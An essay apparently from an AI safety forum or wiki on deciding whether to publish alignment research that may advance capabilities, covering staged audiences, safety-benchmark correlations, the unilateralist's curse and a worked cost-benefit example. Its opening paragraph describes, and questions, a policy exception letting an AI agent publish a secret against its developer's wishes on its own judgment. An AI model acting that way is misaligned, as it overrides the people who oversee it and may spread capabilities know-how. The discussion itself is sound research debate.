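LessWrong's exception, which lets an AI publish against its developer's wishes if it believes that the benefit is large enough, is unusual in this dispute because it favours disclosure. Leake would have a human with a new insight assume that publishing it does harm. The exception's wording does not exclude capabilities. An agent might conclude that the world would be safer if several companies knew a training method that only one of them had, and the exception would then seem to allow the agent to post the method.

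The policy depends heavily on the agent's judgment, and an agent with poor judgment may be especially confident that its secret will help humanity. Asking a moderator is a sensible safeguard, but the policy doesn't explain how the moderator would decide. To get useful advice, the agent would also have to reveal at least some of the secret to a moderator who may be unable to check whether it is true.

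## How can an author decide whether to publish a particular idea?

Moderators leave the decision to authors. The most detailed advice on how to make it comes from Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who proposed "differential publishing" in April 2023. Under their proposal, authors choose how widely to circulate a result based on how much it helps capabilities relative to alignment.

### A ladder of audiences

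*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* describes four ways to publish, each of which takes more work and usually reaches more people than the last:

1. Send a private draft to a few people who would benefit from it and will keep it confidential. This circle usually leaves out newcomers.
2. Post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Probably no other public venue has such a high share of readers who care about alignment.
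3. Put a paper on a preprint server, which is the least that academics expect before they count something as research.
4. Submit it to a major conference, where the readers are more numerous and more varied.

An author can also stop short of the first step and keep private notes. How widely an idea spreads can depend more on promotion than on the venue. After a Twitter thread about Neel Nanda's research on "grokking" (when a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples) went viral, the work spread widely among academics who study interpretability. An author who wants only forum readers should therefore avoid advertising the post, but can't stop others from doing so.

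Hobbhahn and Chan would start results with high potential to advance capabilities on the first step and publish the rest widely. They worry most about basic insights into how networks work, because these can lead to new designs or training methods. They worry less about ways of detecting what a network has learned, such as probes, which read a concept off its internal signals. A paper that reports one more example of a mechanism researchers already understand carries very little risk, so it can go straight to a conference.

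The low rating for detection tools may not last. A tool that reliably showed whether a model had learned a concept would save developers training runs, even if it gave them no ideas for building a better model.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend caution by default because nobody can unpublish an idea. A commenter on *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* objected that almost every internet comment is irreversible too, and wanted some reason to expect large consequences.

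Most publishing decisions have little impact and a few have a great deal, so an author can't learn much from having done no harm so far. Suppose one publication in 20 does serious damage. Someone who publishes five things still has a 77% chance of doing no serious damage. That record is even less informative if the five were minor results and the sixth is a major discovery, because the earlier results couldn't have done as much harm.

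### Tests for a single idea

The ladder is only useful to an author who can tell which results are risky. Hobbhahn and Chan's test is whether the work helps alignment more than capabilities. They doubt that the two can be separated easily, since better tools probably help both in proportion. One of their readers went further and expected that people would often learn which of the two an insight had helped more only years after its publication.

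*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* tries to quantify this test by adapting a rough model from Paul Christiano. In Christiano's version, safety researchers are 1 to 10% of all AI researchers, and they accidentally speed up capabilities by about 10% as much as if they worked on them directly. A month's progress in capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month's progress in safety does good. Multiplying the three numbers puts the harm at 1 to 10% of the benefit. The adapted version estimates the same quantities for the people who would use one particular publication. This is sensible because an average over the whole field hides the few results that matter. However, the post admits that hard numbers for one publication are nearly impossible to find.

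An idea that helps alignment much more than capabilities can still lead to a bad outcome. In a separate discussion, one researcher imagined a method that solves much of the alignment problem and does nothing for capabilities. If companies mistook it for a complete solution, they might go ahead with a system they would otherwise have delayed. Someone replied that the author could describe the method's flaws, and that many companies will go ahead whether or not they have a solution. The first researcher mostly agreed, but said a warning wouldn't help people who don't believe the remaining problem exists.

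An author can also ask whether capabilities researchers would find the idea and publish it anyway before it matters. If they would, some say that publishing it does little harm, while Steven Byrnes says that staying silent has little downside, because the author can work on something else until the idea comes out. If others would publish it within a few weeks, both are right and the decision hardly matters. If they would take two years, publishing now could do more harm, but staying silent would leave alignment researchers without the idea for those two years.

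A researcher who had worked at Conjecture proposed a stricter test. Under it, people should call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong evidence that it works on real systems at scale and improves capabilities more than a typical conference paper. The idea would also have to be new to the field and have no particular value for safety. This test would keep newcomers from worrying about untested hunches, and it fits Leo Gao's view that ideas have little value until someone shows they work.

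A critic thought that the test would miss the early pieces of a new approach to AI. For example, an obscure model of one part of the brain could be a step towards AGI without improving any current system. The critic also thought that it matters who is speaking, since people ignore most strangers but listen to a famous researcher giving a keynote talk, or to anyone who releases working code. So the same idea may be safe for one author to publish and risky for another.

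Before the question of publishing comes up, Nanda and Stephen Casper would ask whether the author should be working on something else. Casper adds that if people do take on risky work, they should have no financial stake in its success. This advice can't help an author decide what to do with a surprising result they already have, but it can help them choose what to work on next. If they keep finding reasons to hide their results, they are probably in the wrong line of research.

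An author can check a tested method against most of the tests by running experiments and searching the literature, but for an insight the answers depend on what other people will do with it. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post suggested looking for a specific route to harm. A physicist who sees how a result could lead to a bomb has a reason to withhold it, but hiding physics in general because it might lead to one would achieve almost nothing. Looking for a specific route is a good rule for ordinary work, though it will miss harms that the author can't foresee.

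### Can anyone measure the balance?

Dan Hendrycks, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed measuring safety and capabilities separately, an idea that came up in the argument over Nate Soares's request. He gave the example of detecting trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off). If a technique improves detection without changing general performance, it counts as differential progress.

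He and his colleagues later applied a similar idea to the tests themselves. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. This single "capabilities score" accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

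| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.332 |
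| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.284 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

For comparison, the general benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capabilities. A company could raise its scores on those by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the team calls "safetywashing".

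The choice of metric can decide the answer. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of 0.201. The Brier score mixes calibration with a second quantity that improves as the model gets more answers right. It can be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but differences between models' scores mostly reflect accuracy.

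Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's forum summary, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and have more safety training, so a correlation may reflect the order in which companies adopted safety techniques. They also pointed out that someone could lower the correlation by choosing different models. A team member agreed that the correlations depend on the models and might not last, and called them a starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as AI improves.

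Later work has supported the warning. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. The correlation between two of the benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. R-Judge, another benchmark, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when the score covered both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it covered only the safe ones. On R-Judge's official score, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models that gave valid results.

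*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. An improvement on one safety benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a safety benefit than an author might assume.

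These studies are more informative about benchmarks than about individual ideas. Researchers can compare benchmark scores across dozens of models, but an author needs to know the effect of one idea, which may not follow the overall correlation. For example, more capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but a particular technique might improve a model's score without making it more capable.

Hendrycks's original proposal is more useful for a method than for an insight, because an author can test models of several sizes with and without a method but can't do the same with an insight. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. No test on a model can show who will read a paper or how soon those readers would have had the idea themselves.

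Even with perfect measurements, an author would still have to judge what counts as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 may be worse than GPT-2 in one respect, because it is capable enough to produce harmful material on weapon design. The author has to decide how bad an improvement in capabilities is before weighing it against anything else.

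Two commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* discussed testing more directly whether interpretability writing helps people build AI, by asking good machine learning engineers what others should read to become better at the job. One offered an even bet that nothing by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, would be among the ten most common answers. The other expected some of his work to be mentioned but wanted better odds to bet that it would make the top ten. Such a survey would at least reach the people who might use the research, though it would miss a rare reader who turns one paper into a new design.

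### When one optimist is enough

Authors as a group can publish too much even when each one judges carefully. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If they disagree about whether an action is good, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

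Suppose several researchers independently have the same idea, and publishing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each researcher's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of researchers will then wrongly think that publishing does good. If each researcher has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of *N* researchers publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

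| Researchers who have the idea | Chance that someone publishes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. An author who suspects that others have had the same idea and kept quiet should treat their silence as evidence against publishing and require a stronger case for it. In one version of the model, when two people are able to act, each should do so only if they estimate the value of acting at 0.54 or more. With four people, that threshold rises to 1.

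However, one person's restraint does little to prevent publication. If one of the ten researchers decides never to publish, the chance that the idea gets published falls only from 82% to 79%. The curse is worst when many people have the idea, which is also when one author's silence is least likely to keep it secret. The curse is therefore a better argument for a shared rule than for individual caution.

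If five researchers with independent errors take a majority vote and respect the result, the chance that they publish the harmful idea falls from 58% to about 3%. Ajeya Cotra's survey was a looser check of this kind. But colleagues with the same training and friends tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five are wrong for the same reason, the vote doesn't help. A vote among the discoverers also leaves out some of the most cautious people, because those who avoided the subject as dangerous won't have made the discovery.

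Consulting people about a dangerous idea reveals it to them, but an author can limit this by describing only the kind of result and its likely effects, or by showing the idea to one experienced person. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a rule that requires no consultation. Someone considering an action imagines a vote among everyone who could take it, and goes ahead only if a majority would approve. This works badly for people who assume everyone agrees with them, but it should still stop some authors who know they are unusually optimistic.

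The curse reverses when every member of a group has a veto, because the most pessimistic member then decides. With errors of the same size, five people who each have a veto would block a good idea, worth +1, 58% of the time. Conjecture's rule has this weakness, because it requires every member of a secret project to agree before its results can spread.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity, since many people now admired for their discoveries or for exposing wrongdoing acted against the wishes of their peers. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards originality, so it may need more restraint than it once did. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes their concession about history central to its case against the principle of conformity. Alignment forums may already reward caution too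 much, as one commenter thought LessWrong did with caution about capabilities. If so, telling authors to conform would make an existing bias worse.

### A worked decision

Suppose the earlier researcher's change, which makes a model's reasoning easier to inspect, also cuts training costs by 5%. The figures in this example are illustrative.

If the computation available to the leading companies grows fourfold each year, a 5% saving puts them ln(1/0.95)/ln 4 = 0.037 years ahead, or about 13.5 days. That is the most harm the saving can do if it works at full scale and has no lasting side effects such as extra investment. Publication does harm only if nobody else would have found the idea before dangerous AI arrives. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected harm from full publication is 13.5*q* days.

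The benefit is harder to estimate. The author might ask how many days' delay in dangerous AI would be worth as much as having everyone able to use the inspection method. Call this *S*. The other options secure only part of the benefit and cause only part of the harm:

| Option | Share of the safety benefit | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold everything | 0% | 0% |
| Circulate to about 20 trusted people | 30% | 10% |
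| Publish the safety result without mentioning the saving | 70% | 60% |
| Publish everything | 100% | 100% |

The third option, leaving out the saving, still causes most of the harm of full publication, because anyone who trains a model this way will soon notice the lower bill. It also loses some of the benefit, because the saving gives companies a reason to adopt the method.

In the first case, *S* is six days and *q* is 20%. The expected harm of full publication is 2.7 days, so the net gain is 3.3 days. The table shows this case, followed by three others that each change one assumption. The best option in each column is in bold.

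| Option | Starting case | *q* is 80% | *S* is half a day | Omitting the saving mostly hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Trusted circulation | +1.5 | **+0.7** | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| Safety result alone | +2.6 | −2.3 | −1.3 | **+3.7** |
| Full publication | **+3.3** | −4.8 | −2.2 | +3.3 |

In the last column, publishing the safety result alone causes 20% of the harm instead of 60%. This might happen if the saving came from a separate trick that the author could leave out.

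With the other starting assumptions unchanged, full publication is best if *q* is below about a third, and trusted circulation is best if *q* is above about 36%. The author should therefore spend more time finding out whether other people are close to finding the same saving than debating whether alignment matters more than capabilities. A literature search would help, as would asking someone who knows what the leading companies already do.

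The size of the saving matters even more. If the change halved the cost of training, companies would be six months ahead. Even with *q* at 20%, the expected harm of full publication would be about 37 days, and withholding would be better than the other three options. An author who reasons this way should publish the small improvement but withhold the large one.

For the 5% saving, the best and worst options in the starting case are only about three days apart, so worrying for long could lose more time than choosing wrong. The author could reasonably show the work to a few people for a month while checking whether the saving survives in larger models and whether the reasoning is easier to inspect. If both hold up and others seem close to the same idea, the author can publish everything after a delay of only a month. An author who starts with full publication can't go back to sharing the work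 with a few people after discovering that the saving is much larger than it looked.
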